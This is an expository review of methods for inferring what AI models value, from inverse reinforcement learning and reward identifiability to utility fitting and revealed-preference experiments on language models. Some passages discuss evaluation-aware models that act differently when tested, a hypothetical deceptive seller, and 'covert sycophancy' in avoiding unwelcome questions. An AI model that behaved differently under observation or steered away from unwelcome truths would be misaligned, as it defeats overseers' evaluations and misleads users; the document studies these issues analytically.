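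Rawat and Rust (2026) review IRL and a closely related method from economics in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest real-world use they know of is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips to learn how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Routes chosen with the fitted reward scored 16–24% better on a measure of route quality, so an inferred reward can be useful.

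Many versions of IRL assume that people choose better actions more often, but not always. If Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in situation s, including everything it leads to, the probability of choosing it is

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}}$$

Imagine a courier who can leave the depot by the left road, which leads to a park, or the right road, which leads to a bridge. Either way, she then delivers her parcel. She takes the right road 88% of the time. Because ln(0.88/0.12) is about 2, the right road must be worth 2 more to her than the left. Her choices don't show where along the route this difference comes from. Each column of this table is a reward that fits her behaviour perfectly.

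| | Cares about deliveries | Also likes the left road | Log of her own probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the left road | 0 | 5 | −2.13 |
| Taking the right road | 0 | 0 | −0.13 |
| Delivering through the park | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Delivering over the bridge | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| *Chance of taking the right road* | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| *The same, once both roads lead to the bridge* | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.88 |

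In the second column, the courier enjoys the left road exactly as much as she dislikes crossing the park. As long as everyone who takes the left road has to cross the park, nobody can tell her from the first courier. If the council then diverts the left road to the bridge, the first courier no longer minds which road she takes, while the second takes the left road almost every time.

The general rule is that a reward can change by

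$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[h(s') \mid s,a] - h(s)$$

without affecting behaviour. Here s′ is the next state, γ discounts the future, and h can assign any number to each state. In the second column, h is 5 for the park and 0 everywhere else. Rawat and Rust credit this result, called potential-based reward shaping, to a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng and colleagues. When there is only one step to take and nothing follows it, the rule just subtracts a number that depends on the starting state. That is the same freedom as the prompt-only term in Rafailov and colleagues' formula.

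The third column is the most discouraging, because anyone can construct it without thinking about couriers. Each action's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the courier already takes it. At every point the exponentials of these rewards add up to one, so the future is always worth ln 1, or zero, and her best policy is to carry on exactly as before. When the roads change, this reward predicts that she will keep going right 88% of the time, as she would if acting from habit.

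*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that if the candidate rewards are all of this kind, fitting a reward to someone's behaviour is equivalent to training a policy to copy it. A reward found by IRL therefore adds something to a description of behaviour only if the researcher restricts the candidates, say by requiring the reward to depend on a few features such as distance and traffic. The inferred reward then depends partly on the restriction the researcher chose.

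The 12% of trips on the left road are ambiguous too. Economists usually attribute them to passing preferences that the observer can't see, such as a wish for some shade, while many IRL researchers model the courier as valuing variety itself. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that under standard assumptions the two accounts imply exactly the same behaviour. A language model's answers can vary for a third reason, because a separate program usually picks each word at random according to the model's probabilities. The model may therefore give two different answers to the same question without valuing variety or changing its preferences.

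### Wanting the opposite and planning badly

So far we have assumed that the courier chooses sensibly, given whatever she values, but real agents procrastinate, forget things and misjudge risks. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, therefore divide an agent into a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the agent's skills and biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it.

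Without further assumptions, this is hopeless. A planner that produces the same behaviour whatever reward it receives is compatible with every reward there is. An honest car-selling model with such a planner might have a reward for honesty, a reward for fraud or no reward at all. Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation that fits, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity doesn't help here:

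1. For any planner p, define its opposite, −p, as the planner that does with a reward R whatever p would do with −R.
2. Give the opposite planner the opposite reward. The minus signs cancel, so −p(−R) is the same behaviour as p(R).
3. Measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes each pair. The second program is the first with a few symbols added, so neither is much simpler than the other.

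The car-selling model's goal might be to inform customers truthfully, and it might choose its words well to do so. Its goal might instead be to deceive them, while it reliably chooses whatever deceives them least. In code, the first version takes the action with the highest R and the second takes the action with the lowest −R, which is the same action.

Some empty explanations may be simpler than the one we would accept. For example, one combines a planner that looks only one step ahead with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else. A realistic account of a person has to describe her values and her biases separately, which takes a longer program. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that program length depends on the programming language, and that someone could invent a language in which the realistic account is a single symbol. Their claim is about "reasonable" languages,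 a term with no settled definition.

The agent with R and its opposite with −R act alike in every possible environment, so the difference doesn't matter for predicting the model. It does matter for giving the model what it wants, because someone trying to do that would have to do opposite things under the two readings. It would also matter if the planner changed while the reward stayed the same. For example, if further training made the model better at getting what it wants, the honest seller would become more informative, but its opposite would start to deceive people.

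Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about rewards or planners that the observer cannot derive from any amount of observation. They point out that people often agree about who is being irrational, so people must already share some of these assumptions.

One assumption of this kind is that a motivation is a state that favours whatever actions the system *believes will lead to* a result. Under this definition, the perfectly perverse seller has no motivation to deceive customers, because it avoids whatever it believes would deceive them. But the definition doesn't settle milder cases. Suppose a model corrects users' mistakes in short conversations but rarely does so in long ones. It may want users to have accurate beliefs but lose track of what they said earlier, which would be a flaw in its planner. Or it may care more about avoiding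 conflict as a conversation goes on. Evidence about its memory would help decide between these, but a general preference for simple explanations probably wouldn't.

### Different desires with different beliefs

Even if an agent plans perfectly, its behavior can leave its desires ambiguous, because what it does also depends on what it believes. For example, a model might give accurate answers because it wants them to be accurate, or because it wants users' approval and believes that accuracy will win it.

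To an agent that wants approval, accuracy is worth the value of approval multiplied by how much the agent thinks accuracy raises its chance of approval. If approval is worth 4 and accuracy raises the chance by 50 percentage points, accuracy is worth 2. If approval is worth 20 and accuracy raises the chance by 10 points, accuracy is also worth 2. Under the same softmax rule as before, both agents give the accurate answer 88% of the time, as does an agent that values accuracy itself at 2. Suppose all three then learn that the next user cherishes a mistaken belief, and that an accurate answer would *lower* the chance of approval by 50 points.

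| What the agent wants | Chance of an accurate answer before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, worth 2 | 88% | 88% |
| Approval, worth 4 | 88% | 12% |
| Approval, worth 20 | 88% | Under 0.01% |

Before the news, an observer couldn't even tell the mild approval-seeker from the desperate one. An observer who didn't know that the agents' beliefs had changed might mistake the sudden inaccuracy of the last two agents for a change in what they want.

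Rawat and Rust explain that researchers usually avoid this problem by assuming either the reward or the beliefs. In a study of professional tennis players, for example, economists assumed that a server wants only to win the game, with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. They also restricted the form the players' beliefs could take. These assumptions let them use where players aimed their serves to infer what the players believed about their chances.

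More often, economists fix the beliefs by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs about the consequences of their actions match the real probabilities. This is reasonable for a commuter who has driven the same roads for years. It is riskier for a language model, which may never have found out how its answers affect anyone and could be quite wrong about who is reading or scoring them. Researchers will draw different conclusions about the model's desires depending on whether they assume it expects its grader to reward accuracy or flattery.

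### Predicting an agent whose goal is known

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that even if we know what an ideal agent wants, we often can't predict what it will do in one setting from its behaviour in another. The paper assumes that the agent chooses whatever is best according to its internal model of the world, that the observer knows what the agent is trying to maximise, and that the agent correctly predicts the effects of every decision in its training environment.

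One example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, and wants patients to have good outcomes. In the training environment, 40% of patients have good blood pressure. All of these patients do well on treatment 1, and half do well on treatment 0. Of the other 60%, a third do well on either treatment. The AI knows this and chooses treatment 1.

A hospital then considers using the AI for people who also take a second drug, which gives everyone good blood pressure. The AI won't necessarily still prefer treatment 1 for these patients. People whose blood pressure is naturally good may differ from the others in unrecorded ways, and the data don't show how the other 60% would respond to either treatment if a drug corrected their blood pressure. The data are consistent with treatment 1 working for anywhere from 40% to 100% of the new patients, and treatment 0 for anywhere from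 20% to 80%.

These ranges overlap, so the AI could coherently believe that either treatment is better. Bellot and colleagues give two internal models that fit the training data equally well. In one, treatment 1 works for 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 for 20%. In the other, treatment 1 works for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. AIs with these two models would have acted identically during training, and both want patients to do well, but they would treat the new patients differently.

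Behaviour does narrow the possibilities. Before seeing any data, an observer could say only that the AI's estimate of treatment 1's advantage lies between −100 and +100 percentage points. The data narrow that range to between −40 and +80. Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when the range shrinks enough to rule out a decision, which depends largely on how common the new condition was in training. If 90% of patients had started with good blood pressure and had responded in the same way, treatment 1 would work for 90% to 100% of the new patients and treatment 0 for 45% to 55%, so the AI would have to choose treatment 1.

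This result limits what an observer can learn from behaviour alone, so a researcher who could read the AI's beliefs from its activations might learn more. Language models plan less reliably than this ideal agent, which probably makes their behaviour in new settings harder to predict.

Inferring a reward is even harder if the agent can tell when someone is observing it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, calls an agent evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on some signal that correlates with being in a test, such as the style of the prompt. The signal can be unreliable. A model that has merely overfitted to test-like prompts also counts, so the term doesn't imply that the agent is trying to hide anything.

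For any policy that behaves well in a set of tests, there is another that behaves the same way when a signal indicates a test and differently when it doesn't. If every test carries the signal, the tests can't distinguish the two policies. Good results therefore show only that the developer has some policy that complies under test conditions, not which one.

Stated like this, the theorem is close to true by definition, and its importance depends on how well real models can recognise tests. But it undermines the usual remedy for ambiguity in IRL, which is to observe the agent in more environments. New tests don't help if the model recognises all of them. Santos-Grueiro accepts that behavioural tests can find failures and measure how a model behaves under the conditions tested, but he thinks that going further requires information beyond the model's inputs and outputs. Observing ordinary use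 would also help where the model can't tell that anyone is watching.

### How more environments and assumptions help

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives the main positive result. It proves that, for agents that follow the softmax rule, observing behavior under the same reward in two sufficiently different environments is enough to recover that reward up to a constant. Observing behavior under two different discount factors can also be enough.

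The courier example shows why this works. Once both roads lead to the bridge, the three rewards in the table predict different chances of her taking the right road, so a few weeks of deliveries would rule out at least two of them. Other changes to her route would not help tell the rewards apart. For example, if the council resurfaced the bridge but left the park where it was, the second courier's fondness for the left road would still cancel out her dislike of crossing the park.

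*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the general condition for failure. Suppose a researcher reshapes the same reward twice, using one function h in the first environment and another in the second. If the two results can be made identical while differing from the original by more than a constant, the two environments aren't enough to identify the reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) turns this kind of condition into a calculation. With 10 states and two environments, there are 20 unknown values, one for each state in each environment, and the observations must determine all of them except one, which is the harmless constant.

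These theorems require that the agent has the same reward in both environments. That is plausible for a person who commutes by car one week and by train the next. But a language model's environment is largely its prompt, and a new prompt may change what the model is trying to do as well as what its actions will achieve. One possibility Goldstein and Levinstein describe is that each session produces a separate agent with its own desires. If so, combining observations from two sessions would mix the behavior of two agents whose rewards may differ.

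A researcher can also add an assumption instead of an environment. A common one is to fix the reward of a single "anchor" action in every situation. For a language model, the anchor might be refusing to answer, with a reward of zero for every prompt. But if the model is more drawn to refusing some requests than others, the assumption is false, and the fitted reward will fit every observation but still give wrong predictions about new situations. Rawat and Rust call such assumptions "far from innocuous". They also cite work showing that some predictions are the same for every reward that fits the observations, so a researcher who needs only one of those predictions doesn't have to find the true reward.

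Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call the set of rewards that fit the evidence the feasible set. Each new demonstration or comparison can shrink this set but not enlarge it. Most existing methods pick an arbitrary member of the set and treat it as the true reward. Lazzati and Metelli instead recommend the decision that does best in the worst case across the set, and use the loss in that worst case to measure how uninformative the evidence is for the decision at hand.

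If the three rewards in the courier's table were the only candidates, the predictions for the diverted road would be 0.50, 0.01 and 0.88. The safest forecast is the midpoint of the extremes, about 0.44, which can be wrong by at most 0.44, but none of the three rewards predicts that value. Lazzati and Metelli similarly find that the safest reward to report may not fit the evidence. Because the error could be as large as 0.44, the evidence is nearly useless for predicting behaviour on the diverted road, although it determines the courier's behaviour on the old roads exactly.

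### Fitting a theory of politeness to language models

*Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of inference to chat assistants. It narrows the candidates by using strong assumptions from a psychological theory of how people balance honesty and kindness. In a typical scenario, someone asks what a speaker thought of their cake, and the prompt gives the speaker's real opinion as one to five stars. The language model then picks what the speaker would say from four descriptive words and their negations, such as "not amazing".

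The theory gives each option three kinds of value. Informational value is high if a listener would probably work out the true rating. Social value is high if the listener would believe the rating was good. Presentational value is high if the speaker would seem to have the balance of honesty and kindness they want to project. The speaker weights each value, adds them up, and chooses by the softmax rule. The team then looked for the weights that best explained each model's choices.

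A simplified case with only informational and social value shows how a speaker's choices reveal the weight they give each. The cake deserves one star. A listener who hears "terrible" thinks there is an 80% chance of one star and a 20% chance of two. If she hears "not amazing", she thinks one, two, three and four stars are equally likely. In the theory, informational value is the natural logarithm of the probability she gives the true rating, which is −0.22 for "terrible" and −1.39 for "not amazing". Social value is the average number of stars she expects, which is 1.2 for "terrible" and 2.5 for "not amazing". If the two weights add up to one, a speaker is indifferent between the phrases when the weight on information is 0.53. Someone who usually says "terrible" puts more weight than that on information, and someone who usually says "not amazing" puts less.

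The calculation requires an estimate of what the speaker thinks the words mean. Otherwise, a difference in beliefs could be mistaken for a difference in values. Murthy and colleagues therefore asked each model separately whether a speaker who gave the cake a certain rating thought it was described by a word such as "amazing". This measures part of what the model believes, and the rest comes from the theory's assumptions about how listeners reason.

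The team tested assistants from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that were current in early 2025, at up to three levels of reasoning effort. The versions that reasoned before answering put more weight on information than on kindness. Instructions to be informative, kind or both shifted the weights in the expected directions, and by more than they had shifted people's weights in the original study.

They also followed smaller open models through preference training, combining two starting models, two preference datasets and two training methods. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. After that, the choice of starting model appeared to matter more than the choice of dataset or method. The team had expected the two datasets to produce different weights, because one rewarded truthfulness and the other put more emphasis on harmlessness. Christian and colleagues similarly found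 that reward models kept some of the leanings of the language models they came from.

Murthy and colleagues checked the fit by using the weights to predict choices they had held back. The average squared error was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly chosen weights. The fitted weights clearly capture something, but random weights are a weak baseline. A more demanding test would compare the theory with a rival account of the same choices, such as that the model ignores both honesty and kindness and picks whatever it predicts people would usually say. The theory has no term for this motive, so a model that had it would still receive weights for information and kindness. If it imitated people well, those weights would look reassuringly like a person's.

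In the basic version, the team asked the model what a named speaker "would be most likely to say", which calls for a prediction of someone else's behaviour. The team also used versions in which the model is the speaker or the speaker's assistant, and averaged over all three for some of its results. This average mixes the model's predictions about other people with its own choices. If a model predicts that people will be tactful about bad cakes but would be blunt itself, its averaged weight will fall somewhere in between and describe neither its prediction nor its own behaviour.

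## Utilities fitted to a model's choices

Murthy and colleagues needed a theory of politeness to know which motives to look for. Another approach starts without a list of motives. Researchers describe two outcomes, ask a model which it prefers, and repeat this for thousands of pairs. They then fit a utility to each outcome. Some researchers take these utilities as evidence that language models have values of their own.

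### From forced choices to numbers

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), applied this method to 23 language models. It works as follows:

1. Write 500 short descriptions of outcomes. They include receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, a fall in global poverty and an asteroid devastating the Earth.
2. Show the model two of them and ask, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" It may answer only "A" or "B".
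3. Ask about each pair 20 times, ten times in each order, and record how often the model picks each outcome.
4. Fit provisional utilities, then ask mostly about pairs whose utilities are close and outcomes that have had few comparisons. This takes 8,965 pairs out of a possible 124,750.
5. Fit the final utilities and test them on randomly chosen pairs that played no part in the fitting.

The fitting uses a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of an outcome as something that varies from one occasion to the next. Each outcome x has a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability that the model picks x over y is

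$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(x)-\mu(y)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\sigma^2(y)}}\right)$$

Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given number. Suppose a kayak has a mean of 0.9, a coffee mug has a mean of 0.1, and both have a variance of 0.32. The fraction is 0.8/0.8, or 1, and the predicted chance of picking the kayak is 84%. With variances of 1.28, the same means would give 69%. The Bradley-Terry model has only one number per option, so it can't represent an outcome that makes the choices unusually erratic.

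As with reward-model scores, zero has no special meaning, so a negative utility doesn't show that the model dislikes an outcome.

### How coherent the choices are

Utilities can be fitted to any set of answers, even those of a program that picks letters at random, so the evidence is in how well they fit. The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to random answers correctly predicted 50.3% of held-out choices, while those fitted to the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o predicted 92.0%.

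The team also looked for cycles, such as preferring a kayak to a mug, a mug to a horse, and a horse to a kayak. Choosing by coin flip would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options, while the largest models produced one in fewer than 1%. More capable models were generally more coherent. The accuracy of the utilities correlated at 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results.

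GPT-4o's utilities stayed much the same when the team translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options or put long logs of programming work before them. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the method with outcomes in which different numbers of people or animals survive. The fitted utilities almost always rose with the number saved (the average rank correlation was 0.9998).

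A model sometimes picks "A" whichever outcome is listed first. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the model has to choose one outcome. GPT-4o always answered "A" when the choice was between $3,000 and a car, but it had a definite preference when the sum was $1,000 or $10,000. Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into a 50–50 split, which makes the utilities fit much better.

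### Exchanging lives for lives

The most disturbing results concern how models trade some lives against others. For each country X, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utilities of outcomes involving N lives:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

The researchers then calculated how many lives from one country had the same utility as a given number from another. They report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. A model that ranks people this way may deny it if asked directly.

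Even a weak bias can produce an exchange rate of ten if the model responds only slightly to the number of lives. Suppose the variances are 0.5, and one Japanese life has a mean utility 0.23 higher than one American life. A model with these utilities would save the Japanese person over the American 59% of the time. If $a$, which measures how strongly the model responds to the number of lives, is 0.1 for both countries, it takes ten American lives to make up the difference, because 0.1 × ln 10 is 0.23. If $a$ is 1, it takes only 1.26.

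The ranking may also depend on the lack of a neutral answer. In an experiment from *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), models compared lives from the same countries on a five-point scale, with a midpoint for valuing the lives equally, and on a four-point scale with no midpoint. A hierarchy of countries appeared when models had to use the four-point scale.

Averaging a model's choices over both orders of the options removes the effect of always picking "A", but it keeps a slight, consistent leaning that the model would set aside if it could call the lives equal. Whether that leaning counts as a bias depends on what the model would do when it could also treat people equally.

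### From coherence to values

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense". If values are supposed to be motivations, the argument needs several steps:

1. Large models' choices have few cycles, and one set of utilities predicts choices that it wasn't fitted to.
2. Random answers, or unrelated reactions to the wording of each pair, would almost never produce this pattern.
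3. So the model has some consistent way of ranking the outcomes.
4. The ranking expresses the model's own evaluation of the outcomes.
5. That evaluation also guides what the model does outside the questionnaire.
6. So the model has values that can move it to act.

The experiments support the first three steps well. The fourth step depends on how the model interprets the question. The prompt describes the options as "observations about the state of the world" and does not imply that answering "A" will cause one outcome or prevent the other.

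The model's answer could reflect which news it would welcome more. This is close to what $V(A)$ measured in Lewis's argument about desire, and it depends on what the model already believes. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that a model which thinks cancer has been cured might give a low utility to learning that it has been. Similarly, news that someone has survived a serious illness may be more welcome if they live in a place where few people survive it, because it suggests that the hospitals there are improving. A model could answer on that basis and still treat patients from both kinds of place alike.

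A model's answer could also be a guess about what someone else would say. Mazeika and colleagues told a model to answer as various American politicians and fitted utilities to the results. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. The utilities fitted to the Trump answers are not evidence that the model itself wants what Trump wants. When the prompt names nobody, the answers may still describe what the model expects a typical person, or a good assistant, to prefer.

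The model's answer could also be advice. A model that thinks donors should support health care in poorer countries might pick the outcome it would recommend to a donor. Its exchange rates would then partly reflect where it thinks money does the most good.

These readings lead to different predictions. Suppose a hospital network uses GPT-4o to decide which patients an air ambulance collects first. If the exchange rate measures how strongly the model is motivated to save people of each nationality, Japanese patients should get priority over Americans with the same injuries. If the model was ranking news, guessing or advising donors, they may not get priority. The questionnaire gives little reason to expect one result over the other, and the dispatcher's instructions and the patients' records would probably affect the decision far more than nationality.

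### Coherent beliefs would look the same

Even if the ranking is the model's own evaluation, it might consist only of beliefs. Suppose a model were asked which of two cities has more people, for thousands of pairs drawn from 500 cities. A well-informed model's answers would contain hardly any cycles. One number per city would predict its answers to new questions, and the fitted variances would be larger for cities whose size it was unsure of. More capable models would be more coherent because they know more geography. None of this would suggest that the models want cities to be large.

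A model with consistent beliefs about which outcomes are good would produce the same pattern, so the amoralist could answer the whole questionnaire without ranking any outcomes in a cycle. The model's treatment of gambles wouldn't show whether it wants the outcomes either. If it thinks that winning $100 is worth 0.6 and winning nothing is worth 0, it can work out that an even chance of each is worth 0.3 without wanting the money.

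Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of more capable models resemble each other, even when the models come from different developers. They suspect that overlapping pretraining data is the cause. We would expect this resemblance if models learn what people consider good from similar texts, but those texts might also give them similar motives. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) asks whether coherence is surprising, given that developers train models using assumptions from rational choice theory. RLHF, for instance, already scores all answers to a prompt on a single scale.

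Mazeika and colleagues offer some evidence for the fifth step. They asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, and separately fitted utilities to the possible answers. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time, and smaller models did so less often. The ranking therefore isn't just a product of the A-or-B format. But naming a painting is still an answer to a hypothetical question, and a belief that one painting is the finest would explain both its high utility and the answer.

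The team also retrained a small Llama model to choose as a simulated citizens' assembly would. Its agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. In open-ended questions, it named its highest-utility option 30.0% of the time, down from 36.6%. The retraining changed the model's answers to the questionnaire, but this small model's utilities didn't identify its answer to most open-ended questions before or after retraining.

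### Principles and particular cases

Economists distinguish stated preferences from revealed ones. A language model's stated preference is what it says it prefers when the answer has no consequences, and its revealed preference is what it picks when it then has to carry out the choice or live with the result. Mazeika and colleagues describe their method as mainly measuring stated preferences.

Several studies use "revealed" more loosely, for choices in a described situation. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) wrote 23 questions about general principles and paired each with several concrete cases. One question is whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. In the matching cases, the model controls a car that will hit five pedestrians unless it swerves and hits one person or, in another version, two.

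The team measured how much the probability of following a principle changed between the general question and the cases. If a model endorses a principle in 90% of paraphrases and follows it in 53% of the cases, the deviation is 0.37. The average deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On one question about risk, GPT-4.1's deviation was 1, a complete reversal.

Some of these deviations aren't inconsistencies. One general question is whether people put looks before money when they choose a partner. The model then plays Peter, who has to choose between a very attractive woman and a slightly richer one. A model can answer that most people care more about looks and have Peter choose the richer woman without contradicting itself. In another example, the model first says whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes, then has to complete a sentence about a nurse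 with "she" or "he". If it can't use a neutral word, even a model committed to avoiding stereotypes has to pick one.

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested how much the permitted answers matter. They gave 24 models pairs of values from a list of 16, including truthfulness and privacy, and asked which was more important. They also gave the models 3,000 dilemmas in which different actions serve different values. They ranked the 16 values from each set of answers and compared the two rankings using a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In some versions, models could also answer that the options were equal or that it depends.

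| Question about values | Dilemmas | Agreement between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Must choose | Must choose | Varies widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May answer neutrally | Must choose | Much higher in general; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May answer neutrally | May answer neutrally | Near zero or negative for many models |

Mahajan and colleagues excluded neutral answers from their rankings. In the questions about values, this removes comparisons where the model has little or no preference, so the remaining comparisons are a better guide to its choices in the dilemmas. At least 48% of each model's answers to these questions were neutral, so forcing a choice would have made many weak or absent preferences look definite.

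The same rule can remove nearly all of a model's answers to the dilemmas. If a model takes a side in only 2% of 3,000 dilemmas, 60 choices are left to rank 16 values. A correlation near zero between this ranking and the model's stated values may then show only that the ranking is mostly noise, and doesn't show that the model acts against those values. A researcher could also report a large or small gap for the same model by changing which answers it may give.

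Someone who answers "it depends" when asked to rank values can still have motivations. A doctor may refuse to say whether honesty or kindness matters more in general but be quite sure what to tell a particular patient. A single ranking of values would misdescribe the doctor's motivations, however the researcher elicited it.

Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own stated ranking into its standing instructions before presenting the dilemmas. A few models then chose more consistently with their rankings, but many became less consistent, including all the Claude models tested.

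### When the model has to do what it picks

In all these experiments, the model's answers have no consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object to Gu and colleagues' use of "revealed" for this reason. They ran three experiments in which 20 models from ten providers had to start work on whichever task they picked. The paper defines a preference as a stable disposition to choose some tasks over others, and takes no position on whether models have experiences.

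In the first experiment, the model chooses between two versions of the same task, one with a list twice as long as the other. It writes "A" or "B" and then completes the list it chose. Three tasks are tedious: converting temperatures, converting numbers to Roman numerals and sorting words alphabetically. The other three are creative, such as writing metaphors or crossword clues. The pairs of lists range from 5 and 10 items to 80 and 160, with shorter lists for metaphors.

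A model that always picked the shorter list might just be limiting how much it writes, so Wang and colleagues compared tedious and creative tasks that required the same amount of text. Models usually picked the shorter list more often when the task was tedious. This difference was larger in more capable models, a trend that was clear among the nine that always reason before answering and less certain among the nine that don't. The difference could reflect boredom, but it could also reflect a tendency to avoid errors, since a list of 160 conversions offers 160 chances to make a mistake and a metaphor can't be wrong in the same way.

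In the second experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Of the 200 questions, 180 came from Quora. To write the other 20, the team let models write on any topic, then had a language model devise questions that would prompt similar answers. The free writing was very uniform. An annotating model labelled 84% of 400 essays "contemplative". In nearly every model's ranking, these 20 "leisure" questions came first, ahead of requests to explain a concept or solve a practical problem. Ethical judgements and product recommendations came near the bottom.

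The team also estimated how features of a question affect the choice. They report the effects in Elo points, the units of chess ratings, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A question scored 310 points lower if its honest answer was very likely to be unwelcome to the asker, so a model would pick it over an otherwise similar question only about 14% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, because the model avoids the subject instead of flattering the user.

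The models judged which questions had this feature, and they often disagreed. Questions with unwelcome answers may also differ from others in ways that the team's 15 features don't capture. And the finding doesn't show how truthful these models are when they can't choose the question. A car-selling model might prefer to talk about fuel economy but still disclose an accident to a customer who asks.

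The third experiment used descriptions of professional work from 44 occupations. Models generally favoured professional, scientific and technical work and avoided real estate, though they agreed with each other less than they did about the questions. The team cut off the work after 300 tokens to save money, but didn't tell the models this before they chose.

### Choosing by position

The order of the options also had a large effect, which in some models was larger than that of any feature of the questions. In this table, a positive number means that a model favours the option listed first, and a negative number means that it favours the second.

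| Model | Choosing a question (Elo) | Choosing professional work (Elo) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +483 | +964 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −71 | +410 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −263 | −639 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −64 | +16 |

With a position effect of +964, a model that liked two pieces of work equally would take the first one more than 99% of the time. This bias looks like the simpler Radioman's habit of reaching for a switch, since it doesn't lead to any particular kind of work. Wang and colleagues randomised the order and estimated the effect of position separately, so position doesn't create the preferences they report. But their correction assumes that position adds the same amount to every choice. There is also less evidence about what a strongly biased model likes, because it would usually have chosen the same position whatever the tasks were.

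Position bias also affects the link between capability and coherence. Weaker models tend to have stronger position biases, and a model that chooses by position will produce cycles. When Wang and colleagues left out the most biased models, coherence on the questions still appeared to increase with capability, but less strongly. For professional work, the 13 remaining models showed no reliable trend. They prefer the results for all 20 models because a preference that depends on order is incoherent whatever its cause. That is reasonable for measuring how coherent models are, but some of the apparent growth of a value system may just be a decline in position bias.

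### Preferences that nobody trained

Wang and colleagues describe many of these preferences as emergent, meaning that training objectives don't easily explain them. Developers reward models for doing tedious work, which many customers want done, but have no obvious reason to reward a taste for contemplative essays or a dislike of real estate. The team compares these preferences to people's private preferences, which needn't help or harm anyone else.

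Training may have helped produce a preference even if no training objective targeted it. Human writing contains many complaints about boring work, and a model could learn from it that people choose the shorter list. Aversion to long mechanical tasks might also come from training that penalised mistakes. The team had no access to the pretrained versions of the models, so it couldn't test which stage of training was responsible.

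Models may also choose the leisure questions because they are already likely to produce the answers. The team built those questions from what models write when they have no instructions. Calling this leisure suggests that the model enjoys a break from work, which the experiment wasn't designed to show.

### What performing the task adds

Requiring the model to do the task it chooses removes some of the ambiguity in Mazeika and colleagues' question. A model that picks the list of 80 conversions then has to write 80 conversions, so its choice can't be just a report of which news is more welcome. The tedium experiment avoids more of this ambiguity because its prompt tells the model to pick a task and complete it, without mentioning preferences. The prompts in the other two experiments ask which option the model would prefer, so the model states a preference and then has to act on it.

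Wang and colleagues compare their design to economics experiments in which participants have a reason to reveal their true preferences because they receive what they choose. These experiments often pay in money, which participants are already known to want. Here, the only stake is the task itself. A model that doesn't care which list it completes loses nothing by picking the one it thinks a person, or a helpful assistant, would pick. The design therefore gives a model a reason to choose sincerely only if it already has a preference, and the experiment is meant to find out whether it has one.

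Whether a model has a preference or is only imitating one matters much less for predicting its behaviour than for judging its welfare. A model that avoids long lists because it is imitating a bored clerk will still leave them undone when it gets to choose, so someone who wants to use it for data entry can learn from the experiment whether or not the boredom is real. But if the model is only playing a character, satisfying the character's preferences doesn't obviously benefit the model.

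The choices also don't establish that the model is motivated to avoid tedium. Its only way to avoid tedious work was to write the letter of the shorter list, and it gave up nothing by doing so. A habit of naming the shorter of two mechanical lists would produce the same data. If the model is motivated to avoid tedium, it should also do so in other ways when it can, such as writing a short program to sort the words, asking whether half the list would do, or naming the *longer* list after learning that it will be given whichever one it doesn't name.

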